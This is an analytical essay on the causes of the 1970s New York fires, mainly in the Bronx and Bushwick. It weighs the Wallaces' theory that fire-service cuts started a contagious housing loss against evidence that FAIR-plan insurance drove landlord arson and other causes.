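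### Fires and empty buildings

Wallace reports that the hours engine companies spent working at building fires rose 43%, from 44,000 in 1972 to 63,000 in 1976. The fire department's annual figures, which Wolfe reproduces, show a smaller rise in the number of building fires.

| Building fires | 1969 | 1976 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 47,492 | 56,810 | 44,670 |
| Whole city, vacant buildings | 6,580 | 12,959 | 6,194 |
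| Bronx | 10,937 | 13,996 | 10,054 |
| Bronx, vacant buildings | 1,885 | 4,613 | 2,127 |

Fires rose by 20% between 1969 and 1976, so each one probably took more engine time by the end of that period. This could be because fires were larger or because four-person crews took longer to do the same work, so the engine hours partly reflect the cuts.

Vacant buildings account for about two-thirds of the citywide increase in fires and nearly nine-tenths of the increase in the Bronx. These shares are somewhat too high, because the 1976 category also includes deteriorating buildings that were only partly vacant. Even so, the number of fires in occupied Bronx buildings seems to have changed little. Most building fires were still in occupied buildings, but deaths did not rise and fall with the number of fires. By Wolfe's figures, 310 civilians died in fires in 1970, 245 in 1975 and 289 in 1976.

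Housing losses were severe and very uneven. Wallace lists the South and Central Bronx, Central Harlem, and Brownsville, Bushwick and East New York in Brooklyn among the areas that lost most. The Bronx lost nearly 303,000 residents during the 1970s. Wolfe reports that 134 of its 340 census tracts lost housing, and that 38 of those lost at least half their housing.

Wolfe notes that the other 206 tracts held steady or gained homes. But net figures don't show how many homes were demolished where new ones were also built. Tract 173, which Flood calls the most devastated in the borough, went from 1,539 homes to 2,004, while the number of homes built before 1959 fell by almost half. Flood's figures are also unreliable. He writes that another tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980, but the census shows 836 homes in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

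Bushwick burned later than the South Bronx. Its worst years were 1976 to 1978, when the number of building fires citywide was already falling. During the blackout of July 13, 1977, looters emptied shops along Broadway, on the neighbourhood's edge, and dozens of them burned. Five days later, a fire that began in an empty factory destroyed more than 20 buildings. Wallace says official reports predicted the burnout of Bushwick, Brownsville and East New York long before the cuts that affected them. If so, officials had a warning, but the neighbourhoods were also in serious trouble before they lost any fire companies.

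Average response times, the usual measure of performance, shortened between 1978 and 1981, although the fire department's budget fell by nearly 6% after inflation. In *Retrenchment and Recovery*, Brecher and Horton (1985) attributed this largely to fewer fires as people left and parts of the city became almost deserted.

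## The theory of contagious housing loss, 1977–1990s

New York's shorter response times after 1978 were not evidence that the fire service had protected the districts that emptied. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace had been attacking the city's reliance on response times since 1977. They argued that cuts to the fire service had set off an epidemic in which fire damage and abandonment spread from building to building, and displaced tenants crowded into the next neighbourhood, where the same thing happened again. Wallace compared the cuts to ending an immunization programme during an outbreak.

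### The 1980 exchange

The Wallaces obtained the New York City-Rand Institute's fire reports in 1973. Their dispute with the analysts reached the journal *Management Science* in 1980, after it had published an article by Jan Chaiken, one of the team, on how other agencies had taken up the models. The Wallaces' letter, *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, objected that publishing such an article so late raised serious questions of "professional responsibility and competence" for the team and for the whole profession. (HUD, the federal housing department, had paid for some of the models.)

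Chaiken replied in the same issue with Edward Ignall, Peter Kolesar and Warren Walker. In their *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, they complained that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years, and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. The second point was a fair objection about relevance, but it did not defend the closures.

In their book, Wallace and Wallace's main objection is that the analysts judged plans by response time and availability instead of actual losses, a problem Carter and Ignall had themselves discussed in 1970. The Wallaces also cite a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing the distance to each fire with the damage recorded there. They treat the memo as proof that the team knew its work was unsound, but it is better evidence that the team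 knew what the work was missing. RAND's 1977 study did much of what Ignall had proposed, but only after the city had made most of its cuts.

Some of the other objections are also sound. The analysts sorted the city into seven classes of fire hazard, and the Wallaces point out that East Flatbush in Brooklyn, Astoria in Queens and Riverdale in the Bronx shared a class although their housing was quite different. The models also counted only the time firefighters took to reach the alarm box. The Wallaces estimate that another two to ten minutes could pass before water reached the fire, with the longest delays in crowded tenements. The models therefore left out any extra time a smaller crew needed to get its hose upstairs.

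The Wallaces' attack on the travel-time measurements is less damaging. By their account, the RAND team timed only 15 vehicles, 11 in lower Manhattan and none of them engines. That was a poor sample, but Green and Kolesar report that the resulting formula has held up in other cities. The Wallaces also argue that planning by averages leaves about half of all areas with worse than average service, but that would be roughly true of any plan, including one that doubled the number of firehouses.

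According to Wolfe, who cites the 1980 exchange, the Wallaces had also projected 340 civilian fire deaths for 1976, but 289 people died. Wolfe adds that deaths per 1,000 building fires fell from 6.1 in 1958–71 to 5.4 in 1972–78. The growing number of fires in vacant buildings lowers this ratio, because such fires kill few people (three of the 310 who died in 1970). Without them, the rate calculated from Wolfe's figures still falls, from about 7.5 deaths per 1,000 fires in 1970 to at most 6.6 in 1976. Starting from 1970, the worst year for deaths, exaggerates the improvement, but the comparison gives no sign that fires were becoming deadlier. However, the theory of contagion is mainly about homes, and a fire can destroy a building without killing anyone in it.

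### From a closed firehouse to the next neighbourhood

The chain of causes begins with weaker fire service. With fewer companies nearby and fewer firefighters in each, a fire that would have damaged one flat burns through several. Wallace reports that fire department staff fell from 14,700 to 10,200 between 1970 and 1976.

Larger fires leave damage visible from the street. The owner of a gutted building may decide that repairs will never earn back their cost, and the owners on either side may decide the same about repairs to their own buildings. They stop paying superintendents and maintaining the buildings, then abandon them.

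Most of the displaced tenants can afford only the cheapest homes in nearby districts, often by sharing with another family. An overcrowded flat has more cooking and smoking, more rubbish and a heavier load on old wiring, so more fires start there. Better-off residents begin to leave, which makes room for more displaced families. If the fire companies in the new district are also stretched, the fires there grow large too and the sequence begins again.

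Other researchers had already described abandonment as contagious. In 1976 the geographer Michael Dear published a study of abandoned houses in Philadelphia. He found small groups of them scattered widely over the city. Over time, the scatter stayed much the same while each group gained more houses. Dear compared this to the spread of a plant species, and reported that large groups of abandoned buildings hardly ever returned to the market. John Odland and his colleagues found similar contagion in Indianapolis in studies published between 1979 and 1983. Odland also discussed the threshold above which abandonment would keep spreading.

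Contagion would produce growing clusters of abandoned houses, but such clusters can also form without it. Houses on the same street tend to be the same age, have tenants with similar incomes and depend on the same lenders. If rents no longer cover the cost of heating and repairs, the owners may abandon their buildings one after another without influencing each other. To demonstrate contagion, a researcher would have to show that one abandonment makes the next more likely than the street's condition alone would.

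Dear and Odland therefore give the Wallaces some independent support, but only for the claim that abandonment spreads. The Wallaces also claimed that large fires speed up the spread and that a good fire service can hold it back. The evidence for those two claims has to come mainly from New York.

### When damage starts to grow

In his 1988 paper, Wallace put the theory into an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics. He divided the housing in an area into two kinds. "Infective" buildings are already decaying and can drag down their neighbours, while "susceptible" buildings are still sound enough to be lost. Overcrowding can make a susceptible building infective, and so can an infective building nearby. Repairs make it susceptible again. Together these give:

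d*Y*/d*t* = α*p* + *Y*(*A* − β*Y*), where *A* = βσ − *R*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Y* is the amount of infective housing per unit of area, and d*Y*/d*t* is how fast it changes.
- σ is all the housing per unit of area, susceptible and infective together.
- *p* is the number of people per unit of area in precarious housing, typically overcrowded and badly maintained.
- α is the rate at which their overuse of buildings turns susceptible housing into infective housing.
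- β is the rate at which an infective building makes a susceptible one nearby infective.
- *R* is the rate at which owners or the city repair infective buildings.

The term β*Y* inside the brackets accounts for the shrinking stock of sound buildings left to infect. While little housing is damaged, that term is tiny, and contagion and repair together change the damage at a rate of *A* per year. An outbreak grows if *A* is positive, because damage spreads faster than it is repaired, and dies away if *A* is negative. In 1970 Kirby, the South Bronx chief, had described the condition for stopping an outbreak when he wrote that "rehabilitation must move forward at a greater rate than decomposition".

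A cut in fire service can change the sign of *A* because it affects both rates. Larger fires leave more visible damage, which discourages neighbouring owners and raises β. They also make each building more expensive to repair, which lowers *R*.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Let σ be 1, so that *Y* is the damaged share of all housing, and ignore overcrowding by setting α*p* to 0. Before the cut, β is 0.5 and *R* is 0.6 a year, so *A* is −0.1, and each damaged building damages an average of 0.83 others before it is repaired. After the cut, β is 0.9 and *R* is 0.4, so *A* is +0.5, and the average rises to 2.25. Both cases start with 1% of the housing damaged.

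| Years after the cut | Damaged housing if the city makes no cut | Damaged housing after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 49% |

In a district of 1,000 buildings, reviewers would find 16 damaged buildings after one year, compared with nine without the cut. A cold winter or a single bad fire could account for the extra seven, so the reviewers might reasonably conclude that the cut had done no harm. By the eighth year, the difference would be more than 270 buildings.

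Waiting also makes the damage take much longer to undo, because in this example it grows far faster than it shrinks. If the city restores the old service after one year, the damaged share takes between four and five years to return to 1%. If it waits until the eighth year, recovery takes 25 years.

With overcrowding included (α*p* = 0.001) and the rates from before the cut, damage settles just under 1% instead of dying out. A crowded district can therefore have some burned and empty buildings for decades without being in an epidemic.

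The example assumes a very large effect, with the cut raising β by 80% and lowering *R* by a third. A 10% rise in β and an 8% fall in *R* would be enough to reach the threshold, but even that is a lot to expect from longer journeys, given the small effect RAND estimated in 1977. Smaller crews and missing ladder trucks could have had a larger effect. Wallace gives no measured values of β or *R* for New York, before or after the cuts, so his equation cannot show whether the cuts pushed the city over the threshold.

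The equation also does not identify the fire service as the cause. If banks refuse to lend for repairs, or rents fall below running costs, *R* falls in the same way. Owners who profit from a fire through insurance could raise the number of burned buildings without any change in fire protection. A critic could accept the threshold argument and still think something other than the closures pushed New York past the threshold.

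The full model also includes movement. People leave areas where decay is concentrated, so a front of damaged housing advances across the map behind a wave of displaced families. Wallace thought this fitted the Bronx fairly well while the outbreak was growing, but the model does not explain how the outbreak ended. Its equation treats the total amount of housing as fixed, so damage in the example rises towards 56% and stays there, whereas fires in New York fell sharply after 1976. Wallace said fires fell because the most vulnerable housing had already burned, and he dealt with possible recurrence in a more complicated model elsewhere. He also cautioned that such models are useful for raising questions and not for answering them.

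### The fire records, 1959–1986

Wallace's broadest evidence is an annual index of citywide fire damage from 1959 to 1986. It combines the numbers of building fires, serious fires (those that needed five or more units at work) and extra alarms, which bring reinforcements. He chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of the measures that captures as much of their variation as possible.

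The index levelled off between 1968 and 1972, when the city was adding fire companies. It climbed between 1973 and 1976, during the cuts, and then fell. Nearly all the increase after 1967 was in overcrowded neighbourhoods that already had serious fire problems.

This is the best evidence for the theory in the citywide records, because service changed in both directions and fire damage responded each time as the Wallaces would expect. But it comes from one city with two turning points, and much else was changing in New York over those years. Green and Kolesar mention that alarm rates had fallen slightly by 1972, when the first cuts came. If that was only a lull, some of the later rise would have happened without the cuts.

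Wallace also tried to measure how well crews were controlling the fires they attended. For each month from 1968 to 1986 he compared the number of extra alarms with the number of building fires, using this formula:

index = 0.381 ln(extra alarms) − 0.954 ln(building fires)

A higher value is supposed to mean that fires were more likely to need reinforcements. On his graph, control improved until 1972, worsened after the cuts and was at its worst in the mid-1980s.

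The formula may have produced part of that result. Its two weights are unequal, so the index rises whenever fires and extra alarms fall by the same percentage. Building fires fell by 21% between 1976 and 1978. If extra alarms had also fallen by 21%, the same share of fires would have needed reinforcements, yet the index would have risen by about 0.14. The vertical scale of Wallace's graph covers only about 0.4. The same flaw makes the index too low when fires are increasing, so it may understate any loss of control before 1976.

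Changes in dispatch also complicate the comparison. When the department sends four companies to a fire instead of five, the chief may have to call for reinforcements sooner even if the fire is no bigger. Wallace himself sets aside the values from mid-1975 to early 1977, when fires were at their peak, because the department was too stretched to send all the extra companies that chiefs needed.

A stronger test would have compared districts that lost fire companies with similar districts that kept them. This is difficult within New York, because companies cross district lines and the theory predicts that displaced tenants will spread the damage to the comparison districts. The comparison could have used other cities instead. The Wallaces name ten that adopted the deployment models, including Denver, Yonkers and Tacoma, but report an outcome only for Jersey City, where City Hall and large parts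 of the poor neighbourhoods burned. They give no before-and-after fire rates for any of the ten.

*Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) looked more closely at one neighbourhood, Bushwick, and found that its fires from 1976 to 1978 were patchy in time and place, like an infestation of parasites. Unlike most parasites, the fires had no natural check that would let their host, the housing, survive. The pattern is consistent with contagion, but this study also treats it as established that the service cuts started the epidemic.

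### Where the families went

Wallace used school records to track the movement of families. He compared the hours that engine companies spent at fires in occupied buildings with the number of pupils transferring out of each Bronx school district between 1972 and 1978. The correlation was 0.86, so differences in those hours statistically explained about three-quarters of the variation in transfers.

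That is a strong correlation, but the Bronx had only six school districts. The figures are also totals for whole districts, so they cannot be used to tell whether the children who left had lived in the buildings that burned, or whether poor districts had both more fires and more families moving. Poor families in the Bronx were already moving often before the cuts. According to the city's 1969 master plan, 64% of the borough's black families and more than 75% of its Puerto Rican families had moved between 1960 and 1965.

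The direction of the moves is more informative. A city map of transfers in 1974–75 shows an especially heavy flow from the South-Central Bronx to the West and Northwest Bronx. Fire work in the occupied buildings of the South-Central Bronx peaked that same school year. Tracking individual families from burned addresses to their new homes would have been a much better test, but Wallace does not report doing so.

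Overcrowding moved the same way. The census counted a home as badly overcrowded if it had more than about one and a half people per room. Wallace mapped these homes by health area, the small districts the city used for health statistics. In 1970 the most crowded area was in the South-Central Bronx, where 8.1% of homes were badly overcrowded. In 1980 it was in the Northwest, at 6.5%. That area had not been among the 20 most crowded in 1970. The borough's average had hardly changed.

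Wallace mapped the total hours that engines worked at fires in occupied buildings. From 1971 to 1977, this work was concentrated in the South-Central Bronx. Adding the years to 1980 extends the concentration into the West Bronx, and adding those to 1983 extends it into the Northwest. Crowding had reached the Northwest by 1980, before much of the fire work there. This order fits the theory and is the best support for its claim that displaced families brought a higher risk of fire with them. However, Wallace scaled each map to its own busiest point, so the maps show where the fires were concentrated but not how many hours of work each area had.

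Overcrowding and fire were associated. Across Bronx planning districts in 1972, the correlation between the share of badly overcrowded homes and the average working hours of engine companies was 0.93, but those hours covered every kind of call, including false alarms and rubbish fires. By 1974 the hours no longer rose in step with crowding in the most crowded districts. Wallace took this to mean that the companies there could not keep up with demand. By then, however, the department was sending fewer engines to many alarms, which would also have reduced the recorded hours.

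The evidence about landlords is the weakest. Fire companies file a report after every alarm, but there was no similar record of owners abandoning buildings. As the Wallaces acknowledge, the extent and location of abandonment in New York were therefore not described until the late 1970s. Without dates of abandonment, it is impossible to check how often an owner abandoned a building after a large fire and how often before it. Even in Wallace's account, each area's housing deteriorated before the fires in occupied buildings, which were followed by abandonment and fires in vacant buildings.

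### Drug deaths, AIDS and tuberculosis

By 1988 Wallace believed that the burned-out families had also spread disease. AIDS was devastating the Bronx. One estimate was that 8% to 21% of men aged 25 to 44 in the South Bronx had HIV, and many people there had caught it by injecting drugs. Wallace argued that the fires had scattered drug users across the borough and broken up the networks of relatives, friends and local leaders through which health workers might have reached them.

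He used deaths from drug overdoses to track the change. In 1970–73, the areas with the most deaths were clustered in the South-Central Bronx. By 1978–82 they were spread over much of the borough, and the area that had ranked first was no longer among the top 18. A health area just east of the South Bronx now had the most overdose deaths, as well as the most AIDS deaths between 1980 and 1985.

Five of the nine areas with the most overdose deaths were also among the nine with the most AIDS deaths. Chance would put only one or two of the borough's 62 areas in both groups. The overlap shows that AIDS deaths were concentrated where drug deaths were, which is unsurprising when needles were spreading the virus. It does not show that a firehouse closing had changed where either kind of death occurred.

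The change in the drug map is more relevant, though Wallace counted deaths instead of calculating death rates. An area that loses half its residents will probably have fewer overdose deaths even if the risk to each person stays the same. Wallace defended counts on the grounds that health services need to know where the cases are. Counts are reasonable for planning clinics, but they make it harder to tell whether drug use had spread to new people or existing users had moved. Drug markets may also have shifted for reasons unrelated to housing loss. Wallace compared most of the maps by eye and left the same analysis of Brooklyn and Manhattan for later.

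Wallace also suggested that AIDS could speed up the destruction of housing. Tenants too ill to work would fall behind with the rent, owners would abandon their buildings, and healthy neighbours would flee. In his equations, this lowers the housing density at which decay can spread. He had no data on buildings abandoned for this reason.

Tuberculosis has a smaller part in the 1988 paper. Wallace presents it as a disease of extreme poverty that AIDS was coming to resemble, but he includes no map or count of cases. Wallace and Wallace (1993) broadened the claim considerably, predicting that HIV and other resurgent contagious diseases would spread from decaying districts of large cities to smaller cities and suburbs. Infections often spread from large cities to smaller ones whatever happens to the housing, so this pattern would be only weak evidence that urban decay was driving the diseases.

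### The second epidemic that Wallace expected

Wallace also concluded from the theory that another outbreak of fires was likely, probably in newly crowded areas such as the Northwest Bronx, Flatbush and Crown Heights in Brooklyn, or Washington Heights in Manhattan. Overcrowding in New York had fallen between 1970 and 1978 as the most crowded housing burned, but by 1984 it was approaching its 1970 level again, and the city had not restored the fire service.

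Bronx dispatch records from 2005 to 2020 show nothing like the fires of the 1970s. Wallace and Wallace analyzed these records in *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires* and found no long-term trend in the borough's building fires. There were, on average, between 5,600 and 5,900 a year, about two-fifths of the 13,996 in 1976. The records begin too late to rule out a short outbreak in the 1990s, but the Wallaces do not report one and still describe a new epidemic as a future danger.

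The forecast's failure is more telling because the city cut the fire service again. The Wallaces list further closures in 1988–89, just after Wallace had warned that the service was already too weak for such crowded housing. By his account, those closures should have made an outbreak more likely.

In the later study, they argue that the danger remains because the number of large fires, which they define as those assigned at least six engines, rose by 24% in the Bronx between 2005 and 2020. The number of units sent to building fires fell by 8%. They blame the growing number of medical emergencies that fire crews attend, which tracked the number of large fires fairly closely over the 16 years. However, both numbers were generally rising, so they would probably have been correlated even if neither affected the other. A modest rise in large fires with no increase in fires overall is also very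 different from the outbreak Wallace described in 1988.

The theory allows for this outcome. If owners and the city repaired enough buildings after 1988, *R* would have risen and damage could have died out despite the weaker fire service. Fewer people per room would also have helped. But Wallace did not say how much repair would be enough, or how crowded the Northwest Bronx would have to become before an outbreak began. Without those values, the theory fits both the epidemic of the 1970s and the absence of a second one, which makes it hard to test.

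## Other explanations of the New York fires, 1978–2025

The leading alternative to the Wallaces' explanation is fire insurance. From 1968, a new kind of policy let landlords insure failing buildings for more than they would sell for. Critics say many owners burned those buildings, or let them decay until they burned. About half the states offered these policies, so researchers can look for their effects outside New York.

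### Worth more burned than standing

Insurers withdrew from many poor city districts after the Second World War. In 1968 a presidential panel reported that over 40% of businesses and nearly 30% of residents in high-poverty neighbourhoods were underinsured because they had trouble getting cover. Congress responded that year by authorizing Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which sold fire insurance to owners whom ordinary insurers had turned down. Insurers that took part could buy federal protection against riot losses. New York adopted a plan in 1968, and 26 states had one by 1970.

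*The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) blames the design of the insurance plans. A plan could not refuse to insure a building because of dangers around it, such as crime or a burned-out house next door. All the property insurers in a state shared the plan's losses, so no company gained much by vetting applicants. Many plans also paid the cost of rebuilding minus depreciation, which in a declining district could be far above the building's market price. *Who Burned the Bronx?*, in The New Republic, describes a landlord who paid $5,000 for a Bronx brownstone and insured it for $250,000.

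In Ellen and colleagues' simple model, a landlord keeps operating a building as long as the rent, after routine maintenance, exceeds fixed costs such as property tax and the mortgage. As the building ages, the rent falls until it no longer covers those costs, and the landlord abandons the building. At any date, the building is worth only the profit it will still earn before then.

Suppose a building brings in $12,000 a year after maintenance, has fixed costs of $10,000, and loses 5% of its rent each year. The owner will abandon it in less than four years and make only about $3,500 from it in the meantime. If an insurance policy pays more than that, the owner gains more from a fire than from keeping the building.

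The model leaves out the risk of getting caught, but three arsonists told a Senate hearing in 1978 that they had hardly worried about it. The model also implies that the owner would have abandoned the building anyway. Insurance means the building is lost sooner, and a fire may destroy neighbouring buildings too.

### What Congress learned in 1978

*Arson-for-Profit* (1978), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists insurance above market value, cover for almost anyone who applied, and poor investigation of arson among the causes of arson for profit. Three of the nine insurance plans that GAO staff visited never refused the amount of cover an owner asked for.

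According to Ellen and colleagues, the GAO found no conclusive evidence that FAIR plans encouraged arson. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Arson in America* (1979) drew on the same investigation but was much less cautious. It repeats a Massachusetts official's estimate that 40% of the state's arson involved the FAIR plan, which wrote only 15% of the state's fire insurance. In Illinois, 33% of the fire claims the plan paid were for deliberately set fires.

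The FAIR plans behind those figures existed to insure buildings that other companies considered too risky, so they would have had more than their share of arson even if the policies had not changed any owner's behaviour. Maryland provides a better test because its plan changed the landlord's incentive without changing the neighbourhood. The plan began limiting cover to market value in 1976, and its fire losses then fell substantially. However, fires were also falling in New York after 1976, so some of Maryland's improvement might have happened anyway.

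### How many fires did landlords set?

The historian Bench Ansfield makes the fullest case against landlords in *Born in Flames* (2025). Ansfield calls the evidence that landlords burned the Bronx and scores of other cities "unequivocal", as quoted in The New Republic. Ansfield also accepts that arson statistics from the 1970s were "notoriously unreliable and inconsistent", as quoted in PhillyVoice's *Landlords set their buildings ablaze in the 1970s* (2025).

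The New York figures do not support so strong a claim about the number of fires, because on each of the estimates below, most building fires were not arson by landlords. According to Wolfe, a senior fire chief estimated in 1977 that marshals would class 25% to 40% of building fires as deliberate if they investigated them all. They actually confirmed between 3,600 and 4,600 arson cases a year. *The History of Burned New York Boroughs*, from CUNY's journalism school, gives a much higher count of 13,752 recorded arsons in 1976, but that is still only 24% of the year's building fires. Teenagers, people seeking revenge and tenants hoping for rehousing set some of the deliberate fires.

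But the number of fires may be the wrong measure, because a small share of fires could have caused a large share of the housing loss. The Bronx lost more than 100,000 homes between 1970 and 1981, or about 9,000 a year. If the typical lost building had 30 flats, that is 300 buildings a year, in a borough that had more than 13,000 building fires in 1975. The New Republic reports that insurers paid out $10 million in the South Bronx in 1974, which would be about $33,000 for each of 300 buildings. Some of that money must have gone on accidental fires and minor damage, so these figures do not show that landlords burned 300 buildings a year.

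The growth in fires in vacant buildings is harder to attribute directly to insurance. An Illinois plan could refuse to insure a vacant building, and newspapers at the time often noted that suspicious fires broke out while tenants were still inside. More likely, the owner collected on a fire in an occupied building and left, and the empty building then burned again. In that case, insurance would have led to the later fires even though nobody made a claim for them.

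### Why did the fires stop?

In *Fighting Fire*, an excerpt from the book, Ansfield argues that the arson ended because tenants forced insurers and governments to make it less profitable. Recorded arson in New York peaked in 1976 and fell sharply after 1977. The state's FAIR plan tightened its checks and dropped some landlords. A 1977 law let local governments deduct unpaid property taxes from insurance payouts, though banks managed to get paid first. From August 1978, the city's Arson Strike Force compiled computer records on buildings. It later developed an index that predicted with 80% accuracy whether a building would burn, and warned the owners of high-risk buildings that it was watching them.

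Of these measures, only the FAIR plan's own tightening came early enough to have started the decline in fires. Building fires fell by 10% between 1976 and 1977, and the plan was dropping some landlords in those years. The tax law came only after the July 1977 blackout, and the Strike Force came a year later.

Even so, the insurance account explains the decline better than the fire-service account does. The city had not restored its lost fire companies, so a stronger fire service cannot be the reason. Wallace answered that the most vulnerable housing had already burned. Ansfield rejects this, and fires kept moving north into Morris Heights, which by 1980 was among the city's worst areas for arson.

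The earlier turning point supports the Wallaces' explanation. FAIR policies were already spreading rapidly between 1968 and 1972, but Wallace's index of fire damage levelled off in those years. If insurance had been the only influence, damage should have risen then, not only after the cuts began.

### Comparing 26 cities

Ellen and colleagues provide the best statistical evidence on insurance. They asked whether FAIR policies increased housing loss in neighbourhoods that had many of them. No complete record of the policies survives, and owners who bought them probably differed from other owners, so the researchers looked for neighbourhoods where owners were likely to need a FAIR plan because private insurers had left.

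They collected insurers' addresses from city directories of around 1940 and 1967 and measured how close each neighbourhood was to them, giving an insurer three-quarters of a mile away 5% of the weight of one next door. If a neighbourhood's weighted total fell between the two dates, they classed it as having lost access. They then followed nearly 6,000 census tracts in 26 cities from 1950 to 1990 and counted the homes in each that dated from before about 1940.

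The method is a triple difference, an extension of difference-in-differences, which compares changes in affected places with changes in unaffected ones. The table shows the average change in pre-war homes per tract between the 1950–60 and 1970–90 censuses, calculated from the study's simplest regression.

| | Tracts that lost access to insurers | Other tracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a FAIR plan by 1970 | −714 | −330 | −384 |
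| States without one | −227 | −226 | −1 |

Old housing disappeared everywhere, but only states with FAIR plans lost it much faster in areas insurers had left than in other areas. This gap was about 380 homes per tract larger in states with FAIR plans than in states without them. After allowing for earlier trends in population and racial make-up, the researchers prefer an estimate of 313 homes, or 29.8% of the average number in 1950. The usual margin of error runs from about 170 to 460 homes.

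The losses were in rented and multi-family buildings, with little effect on owner-occupied homes. The landlord model predicts this, although a weaker fire service would probably also lead to the most damage in crowded apartment buildings. The researchers repeated the analysis using access to law firms instead of insurers and found no significant effect, so the insurer result does not simply reflect offices of all kinds leaving poor districts.

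### How far to trust the estimate

The design assumes that, without FAIR plans, the difference between the two kinds of neighbourhood would have changed in the same way in both groups of states. Only eight of the 26 cities are in states without early plans, and all eight are in the South: Chattanooga, Dallas, Houston, Memphis, Miami, Nashville, New Orleans and Oklahoma City. Many northern cities were losing factory jobs and residents on a scale that most of these eight were not. If that decline was worst in the districts insurers had left, the estimated effect of insurance would include some losses that had other causes.

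Some sign of this problem appears in the 1950s, before the plans existed. On seven of the researchers' 11 measures, including population, the gaps between neighbourhoods were already changing differently in the two groups of states. The number of pre-war homes was not among them, which is reassuring. Once the researchers adjusted for population and racial change, only the trend in rents still differed much. But an adjustment based on the 1950s cannot remove a difference that began in the 1960s.

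The insurance measure is also rough. The researchers could map only 57% of the Bronx insurers in the earlier directory and 45% of those in the later one. In Detroit the rates were even lower, at 21% and 29%. Leaving out four other cities with low rates barely changed the result. The Bronx's earlier directory dates from 1957, so "withdrawal" there covers only ten years. In a 1977 sample of New York FAIR policies, the correlation between the measure and actual coverage was 0.50 in Brooklyn and 0.39 in the Bronx, so many neighbourhoods must be in the wrong group.

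About a third of the eventual loss had appeared by the 1970 census, less than two years after Congress authorized the plans, which seems fast for a new programme. The researchers point out that 13 of the early states already had similar schemes, the first of them in Boston in 1960. Urban renewal is another possible explanation, because the housing census doesn't distinguish bulldozed tenements from burned ones.

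### What the study says about fire service

The study contains no measure of fire companies, crew sizes or response times. If New York closed fire companies in neighbourhoods that insurers had left, any homes lost to weaker fire protection would count towards the insurance effect. However, New York cannot account for the whole result, because the result holds when any single city is removed. The early losses also came before New York's first round of cuts, in November 1972.

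If the estimate is roughly right, insurance was a major cause of the destruction in New York, but probably not the only one. The researchers identified 286 tracts in Manhattan, the Bronx and Brooklyn that had lost access to insurers. At the estimated average of 313 homes per tract, insurance would account for about 90,000 lost homes across the three boroughs, while the Bronx alone lost more than 100,000 in the 1970s. New York's tracts may have lost more than the average, so the difference does not measure the damage done by the fire cuts.

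A second analysis measures fires directly, using records from 43 cities for 16 years between 1942 and 1988. After 1968, cities in early FAIR states had 32% more building fires than expected from their earlier trends and from the other cities, though the margin of error runs from about 4% to 68%. The researchers calculate that New York had 13,000 extra fires in 1978. On that estimate, roughly three-quarters of the city's building fires would have happened without the plans.

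These records have a gap between 1969 and 1978, which covers nearly all of New York's closures and the peak year for fires. The calculation also applies the same percentage increase to every city, so it cannot show whether New York had more fires than insurance alone would predict. An effect of the closures might appear as such an excess.

### The cities that burned without New York's closures

Arson rose across the country. The Senate subcommittee cites an insurance industry estimate of 240,000 arson fires in 1977, up 70% in seven years. Arson incidents in Chicago nearly tripled between 1974 and 1977, and Philadelphia, Boston and Detroit also had serious arson. Memphis, in a state without a FAIR plan, had riots in the 1960s about as severe as New York's. In 1978 it had about as many building fires as expected from its trend up to 1964.

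Over-insurance in declining districts was only one of the motives for arson. In Boston's Symphony Road area, where property was becoming more valuable, about 30 suspicious fires killed five tenants in the mid-1970s. Landlords wanted to turn flats into condominiums but had to give tenants two years' notice, and a fire got the tenants out at once. Tenants traced the ownership and insurance of the burned buildings, and their work led to the arrest of 33 people, including landlords, insurance brokers, police officers and the city's chief fire marshal.

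A city could have a wave of arson without New York's closures or a RAND model. But the Wallaces were trying to explain more than arson. Testing their claim would require comparing how many buildings each city lost for a given number of fires and what happened to its fire service, since some of these cities may have made cuts too.

### Causes that came earlier

Most of the other explanations concern why buildings had become so unprofitable. The Bronx began to lose residents in the 1950s and, after a partial recovery in the 1960s, lost far more in the 1970s. With fewer tenants able to pay, rents stopped covering costs in more buildings. Old housing declined in every group of tracts in Ellen and colleagues' study, which suggests that this would have happened in many buildings even without FAIR plans or firehouse closures.

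Redlining made the fires worse. Lenders refused mortgages in districts with many Black and Latino residents, so owners there found it harder to finance repairs or sell to someone who would make them. Insurers' refusals had a similar effect and led Congress to create FAIR plans. Redlining and over-insurance are therefore successive parts of the same history rather than competing causes.

The Riverdale Press opinion piece *Compel AG to study Bronx fires* says the planner Robert Moses evicted large numbers of Bronx residents and sent families evicted elsewhere to the South and Central Bronx. His Cross Bronx Expressway also cut through Morris Heights, which Ansfield thinks left the neighbourhood less able to organize when the fires came. These urban renewal projects mostly preceded the fires by a decade or more, so they may explain which districts were vulnerable but not why damage rose when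 it did.

Federal mortgage rules could also empty buildings. A speaker quoted in Fire Engineering's *Federal Arson Programs Reviewed At Fifth Annual USFA Conference* said that the government would not pay lenders for certain failed mortgages until the tenants were out, and that the vacant buildings then attracted arsonists.

Weaker inspection removed another safeguard against arson. A 1970 federal regulation told FAIR plans that building-code violations alone were not grounds for refusing cover. The insurance industry disbanded its 100-person arson squad the same year, and Flood says the fire department cut its marshals as arson was beginning to rise. Fewer investigations would have made arson safer for owners. They would also have led official figures to understate arson, so those figures are a poor guide to how much weaker inspection mattered.

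### Starting fires and letting them grow

Supporters of the fire-service explanation have good reason to distrust talk of arson. Moynihan's 1970 memo blamed fires in poor districts on their residents, and The Riverdale Press' *Plague on our houses returns*, another opinion piece, argues that the arson label gave the city an excuse to cut protection. Ansfield also rejects blaming residents. But one can blame landlords for setting fires and still think the city was wrong to remove fire crews.

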